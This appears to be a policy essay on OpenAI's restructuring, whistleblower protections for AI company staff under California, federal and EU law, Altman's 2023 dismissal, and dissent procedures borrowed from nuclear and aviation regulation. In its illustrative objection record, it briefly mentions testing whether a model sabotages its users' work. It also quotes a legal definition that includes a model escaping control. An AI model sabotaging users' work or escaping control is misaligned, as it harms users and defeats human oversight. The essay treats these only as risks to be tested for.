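The August pause is better evidence that OpenAI can restrain itself, but the restructuring probably didn't cause the pause. According to Fortune, the Preparedness Framework had committed the company to pausing development once a model reached the Critical threshold. OpenAI published the current version of that framework in April 2025, six months before the new corporation existed.

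### Going public

Altman once gave a good argument against taking OpenAI public. Shin (2023), in *Sam Altman says OpenAI won't go public now*, reports that he thought he might have to make "a very strange decision" that investors would dislike. Stopping OpenAI's own work to help a rival would be such a decision. OpenAI has since filed confidentially for a listing, although Altman said in September 2026 that it would not happen that year because of "everything happening with safety".

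Stan (2026) points out in *Sam Altman rules out an OpenAI listing in 2026* that the listing had for months been expected in 2027. In June, the reported reason for waiting was that Altman wanted a $1 trillion valuation. The safety explanation may still be sincere, but the delay is weak evidence that OpenAI gave up anything for safety.

By December the company expected to list in the first half of 2027. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026) reports that OpenAI was trying to raise up to $20 billion in the meantime, at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. In September it had wanted $30 billion at $1.4 trillion or more, but investors were less interested than it had hoped. That gives it a reason to impress them with new models. After a listing it would also face analysts' forecasts every quarter, and Caskey and Ozel found more injuries at companies that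 only just met such forecasts. Clause 8 would still forbid directors to consider the share price in a safety decision, but it wouldn't prevent managers who own shares from considering it.

Anthropic, also a public benefit corporation, went public first, in November 2026. Under the design it announced in 2023, the trustees of its Long-Term Benefit Trust have no financial stake in the company and choose some of its directors, eventually a majority. They are more independent than OpenAI's nonprofit board, most of whose members also sit on the board they oversee. But under Anthropic's scaling policy, the CEO decides on a release and only informs the Trust, whereas OpenAI's SSC can block a release. Both arrangements can be undone. The 2023 design let a large enough majority of Anthropic's shareholders change the Trust without the trustees' consent. Anthropic delayed its next model the month it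 listed, so a listed company can slow down when its chief executive wants to, but it is less clear that either structure could make an unwilling chief executive do so.

### Which routes to risk opened and which closed

The final terms removed the most direct way that profit could have led to a dangerous release under the December 2024 plan. Under that plan, no one whose only duty was to the mission could have stopped a launch. The Safety and Security Committee (SSC) now can, and the attorneys general can ask why it hasn't stopped one. The attorneys general also receive regular briefings from OpenAI's executives and the nonprofit's directors, so they may watch the company more closely than they did when the nonprofit ran everything.

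Compared with the 2019 structure, the restructuring could increase risk in several ways. One is that it removed the profit caps, which had made extreme gambles less attractive to investors. Suppose a cautious strategy is certain to return five times an investor's money, while a reckless one has a 1% chance of returning 1,000 times and otherwise returns nothing. Without a cap, the reckless strategy returns ten times the investment on average, so an investor who cares only about the average return prefers it. With returns capped at 100 times the investment, the reckless strategy only returns the original investment on average, so the same investor prefers the cautious one. The caps were so high that they would have mattered only in extreme cases, which are the cases that most worry people about AGI.

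Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology used to exclude AGI, which left OpenAI free not to commercialize AGI at all if that seemed best for humanity. According to Not For Private Gain, this is no longer the case.

Shareholders also gained the power to dismiss directors by a two-thirds vote, though they can remove no more than a third of the board in any twelve months. The Foundation holds 26% of the shares, so removing a director it supported would take about 90% of the other shareholders' votes, or about 83% if new share sales reduced its stake to 20%. Such a removal is unlikely for now, and the Foundation would choose the replacement, but a director who wanted to stop a profitable project would know that shareholders could try to remove them.

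Other routes hardly changed. OpenAI still needs enormous amounts of capital, and its chief executive still has the main say over releases.

The restructuring probably left OpenAI somewhat more exposed to commercial pressure than it would have been under the 2019 structure if the board had fully used its powers. The increase is smaller if Markov is right that those powers never restrained the company much. It is likely to be larger for launch schedules, research budgets and lobbying than for the release of a model that has failed a test, because directors must still ignore profit in that decision. Employees who object to the schedule or the budget are therefore objecting to the decisions where the mission lost the most protection.

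## What definitions of a safety concern leave out

OpenAI's directors must ignore profit in decisions about safety and security, but the memorandum that binds them doesn't fully define those decisions. Legislators and AI companies have written more detailed definitions for a different purpose: to determine which complaints a company must hear and which employees it may not punish for complaining. Much of what Leike, Coxon and Robinson complained about would probably fall outside those definitions.

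### Three complaints from one company

A hypothetical developer has published a safety framework that requires a cyberattack test before every release. The framework sets no length for the testing period, and it lets a committee of directors halt a launch. Over a year, three members of the safety team complain.

- Managers released a model without the cyberattack test.
- Managers cut the testing period from four weeks to one, though testers still ran every required test.
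- The directors voted to make the committee advisory, so it can no longer halt a launch. Two weeks later the company published the amended framework with its reasons.

None of the three employees has found a dangerous flaw in a model.

### California asks for a breach or a catastrophe

California's main law on frontier AI, *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), protects employees who have reasonable cause to believe that the developer has broken the law's rules or that its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to the public because of a catastrophic risk. The law defines this as a foreseeable risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or doing more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model helping with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful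 human supervision, or escaping control.

The employee who reports the skipped test doesn't need to show any danger, because a developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue must follow its own published framework. California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. The California Report on Frontier AI Policy had pointed out that a company could release a model before finishing its own safety tests without breaking any law. The legislature closed that gap by making the framework legally binding. This also gives companies a reason to promise less in their frameworks, because the duty covers only what they write there.

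The cut from four weeks to one breaks no rule, so the employee would have to argue that it creates a catastrophic risk. She may have an easier case if the company described its testing carelessly. Large developers must publish a summary of their risk assessments with each new frontier model, and may not mislead the public about catastrophic risk or about how they follow their frameworks. If the company implied that its tests were as thorough as before, she could report that statement.

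The committee's lost veto is an even harder case. A framework must cover internal governance, but a company may change its framework as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days, as our developer did. If the directors had removed the veto without publishing the change, the employee could have reported a violation. She therefore has more protection if she complains that the company hid the change than if she complains that the change was dangerous.

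The stronger protections also cover only employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing" the risk of critical safety incidents. Robinson, who oversaw safety reports, would almost certainly have qualified, but Coxon, who worked on pretraining, probably wouldn't have. California's general whistleblower law still protects other employees who report a violation, such as the skipped test, but not those who report a danger that breaks no law.

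The threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries in one incident excludes serious harms as well as trivial ones. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes a senior OpenAI safety executive whom the company fired in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. OpenAI said the firing was unrelated to her objections and accused her of discriminating against a male employee, which she denies. Whatever the reason for the firing, a chatbot that harms children one at a time would not normally meet the threshold.

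California's legislature said it wanted "targeted interventions" that balanced AI's benefits against material risks. A high threshold fits that aim and also limits the burden on companies. Some technology trade groups had resisted the bill. An analysis for the California Assembly lists one of them, TechNet, as opposed unless legislators amended it.

### A policy disagreement in federal law

Congress has distinguished warnings from disagreements most explicitly in the law that protects federal employees. Title 5 of the U.S. Code excludes communications about "policy decisions that lawfully exercise discretionary authority" unless the employee reasonably believes that she is disclosing lawbreaking, serious mismanagement or waste, an official's misuse of power, or a "substantial and specific danger" to the public. The law doesn't cover staff at private AI companies, although a scientist who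 tests models for the government could use it.

The policy exclusion began in the courts. In 1999 the Federal Circuit, which then heard nearly all appeals in these cases, ruled against an Air Force employee who had criticized an education program. It wrote that the whistleblower statute was "not a weapon in arguments over policy", and quoted that line again in a later opinion available on FindLaw. A U.S. Senate committee complained that the court had defined protected disclosures too narrowly. Congress then passed the *Whistleblower Protection Enhancement Act of 2012*, which put the exclusion and its exceptions into the statute.

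Without some exclusion, an employee who lost an argument over policy could make herself very hard to discipline by repeating it to an inspector.

The exceptions can still cover a complaint about resources. In December 2003 Teresa Chambers, chief of the U.S. Park Police, told The Washington Post that her force was short of officers. She said accidents had risen on a parkway near Washington, where two officers often patrolled instead of the recommended four. The Interior Department fired her the following year. Staffing levels are clearly a policy decision, but the Federal Circuit held that a disclosure about them could still reveal a substantial and specific danger. It told the board that hears these cases to consider how likely the harm was, how soon it might happen and how serious it would be. Sayidali and colleagues point out that courts have not required a catastrophe. The board ordered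 Chambers's reinstatement in January 2011.

If the invented developer were a federal agency, the tester's complaint about shortened testing would resemble Chambers's. Chambers had accident figures, and the tester would need similar evidence, perhaps records showing that her team had often found serious flaws in the second, third and fourth weeks. A complaint about the lost veto would be weak on both likelihood and timing, because the loss causes harm only if a dangerous model comes along later and the executives then decide to release it.

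### The bill written for AI companies

The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, which U.S. senators from both parties introduced in May 2025, would bring part of this approach to private companies. It would protect current and former employees and contractors who report a violation of federal law connected with AI, a "failure to appropriately respond" to a substantial and specific danger, or security lapses that might let someone steal advanced AI. The bill has no threshold of 50 casualties. In June 2026 Senators Chuck Grassley and Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defense bill, and a draft called the Great American AI Act also included protections. None of these had become law when Sayidali and colleagues wrote in August.

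Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act Suggestions & Policy Analysis*, support the bill but object to the words "failure to appropriately respond". The employee would have to show both that a danger existed and that the company handled it badly. The bill doesn't define an appropriate response, so a company could point to almost anything it had done. In our example, managers could say that a week of testing was their response.

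The problem may be smaller than Gitau and colleagues fear, because the bill protects reports of conduct that the employee "reasonably believes" is a violation. She wouldn't have to be right about the response. The wording might even help her, since it focuses on what the company did. Cutting the time for a cyberattack test could count as failing to respond to a danger that the company's own framework recognizes. How the wording applies will remain uncertain until courts have decided some cases.

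The skipped test was the easy case in California, but it is uncertain under the bill. Skipping it broke the company's framework and therefore state law, whereas the bill covers only violations of federal law. The employee would have to show a specific danger unless she could find a federal rule that the company had broken. For this reason, Gitau and colleagues want the bill to cover violations of state AI laws.

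They also want it to protect outside evaluators, who don't work for the developer but may see that it has misreported its test results. They cite the Sarbanes-Oxley Act as a warning. The act protects employees of publicly traded companies who report shareholder fraud, but labor officials dismissed more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 cases, many because the employee worked for a private subsidiary. Congress later extended the protection to subsidiaries.

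Sarbanes-Oxley may help staff at AI companies that have sold shares to the public, as Anthropic did in November 2026. If such a company told investors that it tested every model for four weeks and then secretly cut the testing to one, an employee could try to report the cut as fraud, and federal law would then protect an objection to pace as a financial complaint.

### Europe's wider definition of a breach

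European Union (EU) law also starts from lawbreaking but defines it more broadly. Under Article 5 of the EU's whistleblower directive (2019), a breach can be an unlawful act or one that defeats the purpose of the rules. An employee may also report a reasonable suspicion about a breach that is very likely to happen. The EU's *Artificial intelligence act* (2024) applies the directive to violations of EU AI rules, and the explicit coverage began on August 2, 2026.

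The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2019/1937* (2019) describes whistleblowers' reports in its preamble as "one upstream component of enforcement" because they give the authorities information. Lawmakers confined the directive to fields where enforcement needs help, people report too little and breaches can seriously harm the public. A complaint that no regulator could act on doesn't help enforcement.

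The AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them using state-of-the-art methods and to reduce large-scale risks, so skipping a cyberattack test would very likely be a breach. Artificialintelligenceact.eu, a website about the act, gives inadequate cybersecurity as an example of something staff could report. The employee with one week for testing could argue that nobody can do a serious evaluation in that time, and that the cut defeats the purpose of the rule even though the rule doesn't specify how long testing must last. That reading of the directive is plausible but untested.

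The veto is a weaker case because the AI Act doesn't require a committee that can halt a launch. A company that signed the EU's code of practice has agreed to assign clear responsibility for managing these risks, and the employee could cite that commitment. But the company could answer that its chief executive now has that responsibility.

The European Commission's confidential channel for such reports, the *AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, is open to people with a professional connection to a company that the AI Office supervises. The directive protects them from retaliation only if their working relationship falls under EU law, so it would probably cover an OpenAI employee in Dublin but not her colleague in San Francisco.

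### What the companies accept

OpenAI defines a safety concern more broadly than any of these laws does, since any good-faith worry about harm counts. Its examples would cover the skipped test and probably the shortened testing. It also encourages staff to speak up about decisions that affect its "ability to carry out our mission", which might cover the lost veto.

Under the same policy, staff who dislike a decision are asked to consider whether managers made it with good intent, sound reasoning and meaningful debate. If so, "disagreement alone does not mean something has gone wrong." This is sensible advice for disputes over minor product decisions. It is less helpful to Robinson, who thought that smart, well-meaning colleagues were making careless decisions, because their good intentions and meaningful debate would count as evidence against his concern.

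Compliance can accept a complaint, decide that it concerns a business decision and close it. AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) found no information about how an employee could appeal or take the matter directly to the Safety and Security Committee. AIWI otherwise considered the policy the most comprehensive published by any frontier developer. It noted that OpenAI doesn't restrict who may use the anonymous channel, which suggests that the company treats all its staff as covered by California's law. It also found no commitment to share reports with officers and directors every quarter, as the law requires, though OpenAI may do this in practice.

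Anthropic uses a narrower definition in the reporting channel it has made public, which covers possible noncompliance with its Responsible Scaling Policy. AIWI notes that Anthropic handles other misconduct under policies it hadn't yet published. Staff can send noncompliance reports to the Responsible Scaling Officer or to at least one executive who doesn't report to that officer. If an investigation confirms a breach that involves a material safety risk, the company promptly tells the board.

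The skipped test would plainly qualify if the scaling policy required it. The shortened testing might qualify indirectly, because Anthropic promises either to keep to the safeguards described in its Risk Reports or to track and report noteworthy changes. If a report had described four weeks of testing as a safeguard, and the company then shortened it without recording the change, the employee could report that. It isn't clear whether testing counts as a safeguard in this sense.

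The third complaint has a close parallel at Anthropic. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer normally approve Risk Reports. But if the company's case for going ahead rests largely on its rivals being dangerous too, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve. The board could remove that requirement by changing the policy, as long as it consulted the Trust and published the new version. An employee who thought the change reckless would have no noncompliance to report, because Anthropic would have followed its procedure.

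| | Required test skipped | Testing cut from four weeks to one | Committee loses its veto |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Protected | Only with evidence of a catastrophic danger, or if the company misdescribed its testing | Only with evidence of a catastrophic danger, or if the company hid the change |
| Law for federal employees | Probably protected | Excluded as policy unless an exception applies, such as a specific danger | Excluded as policy, and an exception is less likely to apply |
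| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (not yet law) | Uncertain, because the breach is of state law | Uncertain | Probably not |
| EU rules | Very likely protected | Arguable | Weak |
| OpenAI's policy | Accepted | Probably accepted, though Compliance may call it a business decision | Possibly accepted, with the same risk |
| Anthropic's published channel | Accepted | Only if it departs from a Risk Report without a record | Only if the company broke its own procedure |

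The table assumes that all three employees are the kind of staff each law or policy covers, and its second row treats the developer as a federal agency. The last two complaints would do better in the table if the employees had evidence of harm, because they would then be reporting a danger and citing the schedule or the veto as its cause.

This pattern is defensible in laws that protect people's jobs, because a judge can find out whether a company skipped a test but isn't well placed to decide how long testing should last. Legal definitions cause trouble when people use them to decide what to count. From 2027, California's attorney general must publish a yearly summary of the reports that covered employees make under SB 53. That summary could show few reports in a year when every developer halved its testing time and abolished its committees. Even people who want separate counts to avoid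 dilution would presumably want to know about those changes.

### The dismissal of Sam Altman

The only public reason the board gave for dismissing Altman in November 2023 was that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Emmett Shear, who ran OpenAI for the few days before Altman returned, wrote that he had checked the board's reasoning before taking the job, and that it had not acted over "any specific disagreement on safety". Shear had no obvious wish to play down safety, since he had argued two months earlier for slowing AI development drastically.

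The law firm WilmerHale then reviewed the dismissal, conducting dozens of interviews and examining more than 30,000 documents. In March 2024 OpenAI published a summary but not the full report. According to the summary, the decision resulted from a breakdown in the relationship and a loss of trust between the board and Altman, not from concerns about product safety or security, the pace of development or the company's finances. The firm found that the board had acted within its discretion, but that Altman's conduct had not required his removal.

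Helen Toner, one of the directors who dismissed Altman, gave a fuller account on a podcast that May. She said the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter, and that Altman had given directors inaccurate information several times about OpenAI's few formal safety processes. In response, Bret Taylor, who chaired the board by then, repeated the review's conclusion and pointed out that more than 95% of employees had asked for Altman's return.

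Keach Hagey, a Wall Street Journal reporter, added details in *The Optimist*, her 2025 biography of Altman. She writes that in late 2022 Altman told the board a safety panel run jointly with Microsoft had approved three additions to GPT-4. Toner asked for proof and found that the panel had approved only one. Around the same time, Microsoft tested GPT-4 in India without the panel's approval. Independent directors learned of this from an employee who stopped one of them in a hallway.

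Toner and Altman also had a dispute about pace. In October 2023 Toner and two colleagues at Georgetown University published a paper that praised Anthropic for delaying its chatbot Claude and linked ChatGPT's launch to corner-cutting by competitors. Altman told colleagues that such criticism from a director was damaging, particularly while the Federal Trade Commission was investigating OpenAI. Toner defended the paper as academic work. She later said Altman had lied to other directors to get her off the board. A person familiar with Altman's view told The New Yorker that he had been clumsy in trying to remove her but had not tried to manipulate anyone.

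In an October 2025 deposition in Musk's lawsuit, Ilya Sutskever, who had voted to dismiss Altman, described a 52-page memo he had written for the independent directors. In it, he accused Altman of a consistent pattern of lying and of setting executives against each other. Much of the evidence came from Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, and Sutskever admitted that he had not checked some of it with the people involved.

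These accounts conflict less than they seem to. WilmerHale was explaining why the directors acted, and a board can dismiss a chief executive because it no longer believes him without thinking any model is dangerous. Toner was describing some of what Altman had told the directors. If she and Hagey are right, some of his inaccurate statements were about whether a model had passed a safety review, which is close to the complaint about a skipped test. A board that learns of a launch on Twitter also can't stop it, even if it has the formal power to do so. But ChatGPT was based on a model customers could already use, and OpenAI's staff expected little from the launch, so the failure to tell the board may have seemed unimportant at the time.

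Classifying the dismissal as a "loss of trust" would record the breakdown between Altman and the directors but omit that some of the disputed information concerned release approvals. The label "safety" would cover those approvals but obscure other complaints, including Toner's that Altman had not told the board he owned OpenAI's startup fund. It would also suggest, wrongly on the available evidence, that the directors had discovered a dangerous model. Outsiders were using the safety label by August 2024, when Senator Warren and Representative Trahan wrote to Altman that board members and employees had "repeatedly warned that OpenAI has sacrificed safety in the pursuit of profit" (Warren and Trahan, 2024).

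The American definitions would not have helped Toner, who was an outside director. California's law covers employees, and the proposed federal law covers employees and contractors. The EU's directive does cover board members.

### What goes missing

A narrow definition can shorten the warning a company gets before serious harm. If the invented developer's committee lost its veto in January, managers cut the testing time in May and skipped the cyberattack test in September, and a model caused serious harm in November, only the September complaint would clearly qualify in California. The company would have two months' notice on the record instead of ten. Most companies that weaken a committee won't have a disaster within the year, so the January complaint is a much less reliable warning, but it comes while there is still time to restore the veto.

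The courts' emphasis on likely and imminent harm also gives employees a reason to wait, because they gain protection as the danger gets closer and more specific. A cautious lawyer might well advise the tester to collect her own accident figures first.

Handling complaints separately can also hide a common cause. A launch date that nobody is willing to move might lead one employee to report a missing approval, another to complain that a manager is bullying testers, and a third to object that her team has lost half its chips. Under OpenAI's policy, Compliance and its experts might review the missing approval, while the bullying would go to an investigator as misconduct. The company might treat the loss of chips as a business decision. Each reviewer could handle their own complaint correctly without anyone noticing that the launch date led to all three.

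Toner similarly said that Altman could always give an innocent-sounding explanation for any single incident, but that after years of this the directors no longer believed him. That reasoning can be sound. If each of five independent incidents is twice as likely with a dishonest executive as with an honest one, together they multiply the odds of dishonesty by 32. The calculation fails if someone has collected only the incidents that look bad, or if all five reports came from the same unhappy colleague. Sutskever's heavy reliance on Murati is therefore a reason for caution. A file of complaints routinely recorded as they arrived would be better evidence than a memo whose author already wanted the chief executive gone.

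The last thing lost is a **record of who objected before an incident**, and to whom. After an accident, many people remember having had doubts. Richard Blomberg's warning about the space shuttle is convincing because he gave it to Congress nine months before *Columbia* was lost. Dated records also help people judge how reliable an objector is. If an engineer called 12 launches reckless and all 12 went well, her managers could reasonably give less weight to her thirteenth warning, though they would need a much longer record to judge warnings about rare disasters.

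The record matters to the objector too. AIWI cites research that more than 90% of corporate retaliation cases under federal whistleblower laws involve people who had reported internally. Gitau and colleagues want courts to presume retaliation when an employer punishes someone within 90 days of a protected report, unless the employer shows otherwise. That presumption wouldn't apply to an objection that falls outside the definition. If the company hadn't recorded the objection either, an employee who was later fired might struggle to show that she had made it.

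## Recording strategic disputes without calling them all safety reports

A company can keep a dated record of every objection without counting each one as a safety report. It can also study, before anyone complains, how a reorganization might affect safety. Regulators of nuclear power, chemicals, aviation and spaceflight already ask for one or both of these practices.

### Reviewing a reorganization before it happens

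Under Licence Condition 36, each British nuclear operator must keep enough money and staff to run its site safely. It must also control "any change to its organisational structure or resources which may affect safety". The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) enforces the condition, and its guide for inspectors, *LC 36*, updated in April 2026, explains how. The operator lists the roles, skills and staff numbers that safe operation requires, which ONR calls the nuclear baseline. Managers who want to change the organization compare their plan with the baseline, grade it by its possible effect on safety and write a justification. The operator normally decides whether to go ahead, but ONR can order it to halt a change and not resume without consent.

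The condition covers changes to the board as well as to the control room. Inspectors also look for companies "salami slicing", or making a large change through a series of small ones. A team that loses 10% of its staff four times has lost about a third of them, though no single cut looked serious.

Condition 36 affects pace only indirectly. Inspectors ask whether the board would delay a program if it lacked capable people, and they treat long vacancies and late maintenance as possible signs that money is short. The price of electricity is a matter for the operator unless a change in its organization or resources might affect safety. ONR can therefore review some strategic decisions without treating every one as a safety matter, and a reorganization doesn't count as an accident just because it needs a review.

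Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) gives similar advice to oil, gas and chemical companies. Its guidance, *Organisational change and major accident hazards*, covers mergers, job cuts and new reporting lines, even when the motive is purely commercial. The company decides whether to make a change, with more senior approval for riskier ones, and HSE recommends that independent experts challenge the plan. HSE cites fires that killed five employees at the Hickson & Welch chemical works in 1992. After a reorganization, inexperienced team leaders had arranged for a vessel of unstable sludge to be cleaned, and their manager was overworked.

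HSE tells companies to list every task that each person does before a change and check who will do it afterwards. If an AI company had done this when the two executives who could halt a launch left, the list would have shown that the head of sales was about to inherit that power, and someone could have objected. HSE also recommends tracking leading indicators such as overtime and maintenance backlogs, starting before the change to provide a baseline. An AI company could track how many hours its testers work in the week before a launch and how many planned tests they haven't finished.

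Aviation has a similar practice called management of change. The *Safety Management Manual* (2018) of ICAO, the United Nations' aviation agency, lists restructuring, changes in key personnel and large changes in staffing among the likely triggers for a review. CAA's *GM1 21.A.239(c)(4)(ii) Design management system*, British guidance for companies that design aircraft, also recommends a hazard analysis for major organizational changes. Under ICAO's approach, the person responsible for making the change signs a statement that it is safe. That person usually wants the change to go ahead, so the signature is a weaker check than ONR's power to stop a change.

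American aviation rules put even more responsibility on one person. eCFR's *Safety Management Systems* (2015) requires each company to name an accountable executive who controls its money and staff, has final authority over operations, and answers for safety. Many critics of AI companies object to this arrangement, but it does prevent the executive from blaming a shortage of inspectors on somebody else's budget. The rules also require a confidential system through which staff can report "issues" and "concerns" as well as hazards. Companies approved to both design and produce the same aircraft must send the regulator a summary of these reports every six months, so executives can't keep them all inside the company.

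### Giving dissent its own procedure

Under rules that the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC, 2023) approved, employees who disagree with an established technical, legal or policy position related to the agency's mission can submit a "differing professional opinion." They don't have to show that anyone broke a rule. They explain what they disagree with, what might happen if the agency keeps its position, and what it should do instead. They also rate the issue's urgency, complexity and importance to safety as high, medium or low.

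Federal whistleblower law excludes most disagreements over policy, but employees at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission can at least have theirs reviewed. Submitting an opinion for review doesn't affect an employee's right to take a safety concern to the inspector general. Misconduct and personnel grievances go through other procedures.

Experts with no stake in the issue examine the opinion and report to a senior manager, who must give the employee a decision with reasons but doesn't have to agree with her. She can appeal to the agency's executive director or, in some cases, to the commissioners. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC’s Decision Making* points out that the employee may nominate only one member of a panel of at least three, so her sympathizers may not have a majority.

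NASA gives some of its dissenters more power. NASA (2013) traces its technical authority system and its protection of dissenting opinions to the *Columbia* accident investigation. Under NASA's *NPR 7120.5F*, the technical authorities are engineers, safety specialists and medical officers funded separately from the program they oversee. When a technical or operational decision would leave some risk to safety or the mission, the program manager needs their formal agreement. Any people put at risk, or their representative, must also consent.

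At NASA, any team member can also raise a formal dissent over an unresolved issue "of any nature", including purchasing and accounting. When there is time, the two sides write down the facts they agree on and explain where they differ. The dispute goes to at least two levels of management above the original decision, and the dissenter can appeal up to the Administrator. If a technical authority and a program manager disagree, the manager may proceed at risk while they resolve it, but must inform senior officials. A company could use a similar rule to keep one objection from holding up every launch.

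This system didn't free NASA from schedule pressure. In June 2024, several thrusters failed on Boeing's Starliner capsule while it was carrying two astronauts to the space station. Michigan Public (2026) reports that NASA's head, Jared Isaacman, blamed more than 30 launch attempts for "cumulative schedule pressure and decision fatigue". He found the leadership failures more troubling than the hardware failures. According to Aerospace America, investigators found that NASA's desire for a second company to carry its crews had at times overridden technical concerns. NASA did act cautiously in the end by bringing the capsule home empty. But independent engineers can't protect a program from pressure that affects the whole agency, and a safety reviewer at an AI company might face similar pressure if they own shares in it.

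### Rules for AI companies

 

The EU's code of practice applies some of these ideas to the AI companies that sign it. Signatories promise to let staff challenge decisions about large-scale risks. They also promise to give the people who assess those risks enough independence and the right incentives to discourage excessive risk-taking. Management must give them adequate staff, money, information and computing power. If a signatory's safety team ran short of computing power today, as Leike's did at OpenAI, the team's leader could cite that promise.

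She might still struggle to prove a breach, because the code doesn't set an amount. It also has no clear equivalent of Condition 36, under which a plan to move the chips would itself trigger a review. The company first judges whether its resources are adequate, and the EU's AI Office can question that judgment.

American legislators have proposed regulating pace directly. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act, which has one Republican backer. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. Officials rather than executives could then make the final decision on that kind of pace, though most of the draft's measures would take 18 months to start. Companies would still need somewhere to record arguments about a safety team's budget or the number of weeks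 it has for a test, because a limit on capabilities wouldn't settle them.

### A record that tags and doesn't filter

The following illustrative record borrows from the NRC's form and NASA's dissent procedure. Suppose managers move half of a safety team's chips to a product launch, and a researcher on the team objects. She answers five questions.

- How could this lead to harm? The team won't finish testing whether the next model sabotages its users' work before the model's release on October 1.
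- How far is the decision from harm? It concerns a process. The other choices are a particular model and the company's structure.
- What is the evidence? She attaches the new chip allocation and the running time of each test.
- What would show that she is wrong? The team finishes every planned test by October 1.
- Who will review it? A safety specialist whose budget and bonus don't depend on the launch.

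The company accepts her objection even if she leaves some answers blank. A reviewer may add a different tag next to hers but can't delete hers. The company can still count hazard reports separately, so they don't get lost among the other objections. It can also search for everything that mentions October 1, and might find that the same date contributed to both a missing approval and a complaint about a bullying manager. An engineer who thinks the company is too slow to release a security tool can use the same form, and her explanation of how harm could occur will show that she objects to the delay.

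The fourth answer lets a company learn from objections without waiting for a disaster. On October 1, anyone can check whether the team finished its tests. Suppose staff make 40 predictions of this kind over two years and 24 come true, or 60%, with a margin of error of about 15 percentage points. Managers would then have good reason to take the next prediction seriously. They still wouldn't know how often an unfinished test leads to harm, because the predictions cover only the first step toward it.

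### Three resignations

Three people who left AI companies in early 2026 show how much these answers can vary. Zoë Hitzig explained her resignation from OpenAI in an essay for The New York Times. Caitlin Kalinowski, who led OpenAI's robotics work, resigned in March over its agreement to supply AI to the Pentagon. Mrinank Sharma, who led a safeguards research team at Anthropic, published a resignation letter in February. The table is an interpretation of their public statements, and its last two rows are suggestions.

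| | Hitzig | Kalinowski | Sharma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision | Putting advertising in ChatGPT | Announcing the Pentagon agreement before defining its limits | None named |
| Path to harm | Revenue weakens the rules on ads, and ads exploit what users have confided | The military uses AI for surveillance without a court's oversight, or to kill without human authorization | Pressure leads people to set aside their values |
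| Distance from harm | Structure | Process | Structure, if any |
| Evidence | Her work at OpenAI, and Facebook's history | How quickly the company acted | His own experience, without examples |
| What would show it wrong | The rules stay as strict, and ads don't affect answers | Records show that OpenAI had settled firm limits before the announcement | Nothing, as stated |
| Reviewer | A researcher outside the advertising business | Directors who can read the contract | Someone who can ask him for an example |

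The clearest claim about risk comes from Hitzig's objection. OpenAI could show ads to one group of users and not to another, then compare how often ChatGPT recommends an advertised brand to each group. If the rate is 20% without ads, the company would need about 6,500 relevant conversations in each group to have a good chance of detecting a rise to 22%. ChatGPT has hundreds of millions of users, so OpenAI could collect those quickly.

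One test showing that the ads follow the rules wouldn't refute her, because she expected the first ads to comply and later ones not to. The company would have to repeat the test and keep a dated copy of its advertising rules. It would help if she had named a year by which she expected the rules to weaken. Her claim concerns manipulation and privacy, so a company that recorded only catastrophic risks would leave it out, even though it is easier to test than most claims about catastrophe.

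Kalinowski accepted that AI has a role in national security. She objected that OpenAI had rushed the announcement without defining the guardrails, and she called this a governance concern first and foremost. So she put her complaint closer to strategy than to safety, although the harms she mentioned were grave. Part of her complaint is easy to check from dates and drafts, and Altman had already conceded that the company shouldn't have rushed. OpenAI revised the agreement within days to strengthen its language on surveillance.

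Those facts support her complaint about the process. They don't establish that the agreement made either harm more likely, and OpenAI said the agreement ruled out both domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. To test that, a reviewer would need to read the contract, find out who decides whether a use is allowed, and learn whether OpenAI would know if the military broke the terms. Most of the evidence may be secret, so a few directors might be able to check a claim that almost nobody else could.

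Sharma wrote that the world was in peril from several connected crises, of which AI was only one. He also said he had repeatedly seen how hard it is to let values govern actions, including at Anthropic. He didn't identify a model, a safeguard or a decision that worried him. His letter doesn't show whether he had seen something alarming, though readers could easily assume so because of his job. Counting the letter as a safety report would increase the total without helping the company decide what to investigate.

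His letter would still be worth keeping, because it would help to date the problem if three more people left the same team and described the same pressure. He might also have said more in a private record, since an employee can name a confidential project to a colleague but not on X. The reviewer could ask about the blank answers in an exit interview.

### What the record would cost

The first drawback is the time that formal review takes. The NRC receives about ten or fewer formal dissents a year, according to Nuclear News' *NRC rolls out changes to Differing Views Program* (2026), yet it didn't always meet its target of resolving each differing professional opinion in 135 business days. In March 2026 it cut the target to between 11 and 21 days. Staff now rank each dissent by its importance to safety, and reviewers work on nothing else until they finish. Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Report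 on Improving NRC Organizational Culture* (2025) had recommended faster decisions and more ways to settle disputes without escalating them.

An AI company that received 60 objections a quarter, or 240 a year, would need about 66 full-time reviewers if a panel of three spent 21 working days on each. If it sent only one objection in ten to a panel and spent two hours on each of the others, it would need about seven. A company worth a trillion dollars could afford that, but the estimate assumes that it picks the right objections to send to a panel.

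People will disagree about that choice. The NRC's executive director, Mike King, told Nuclear News that many dissents are "not all that safety significant". He may be right, but the agency is judging the importance of criticism of itself. An AI company would have the same conflict of interest, so it could ask an outsider to reread a random sample of the objections that didn't reach a panel. If the outsider would have sent a fifth of them to one, the company is screening too harshly. Disagreements over whether an objection concerns process or structure matter less, as long as both tags stay on the record and neither is grounds for closing the case.

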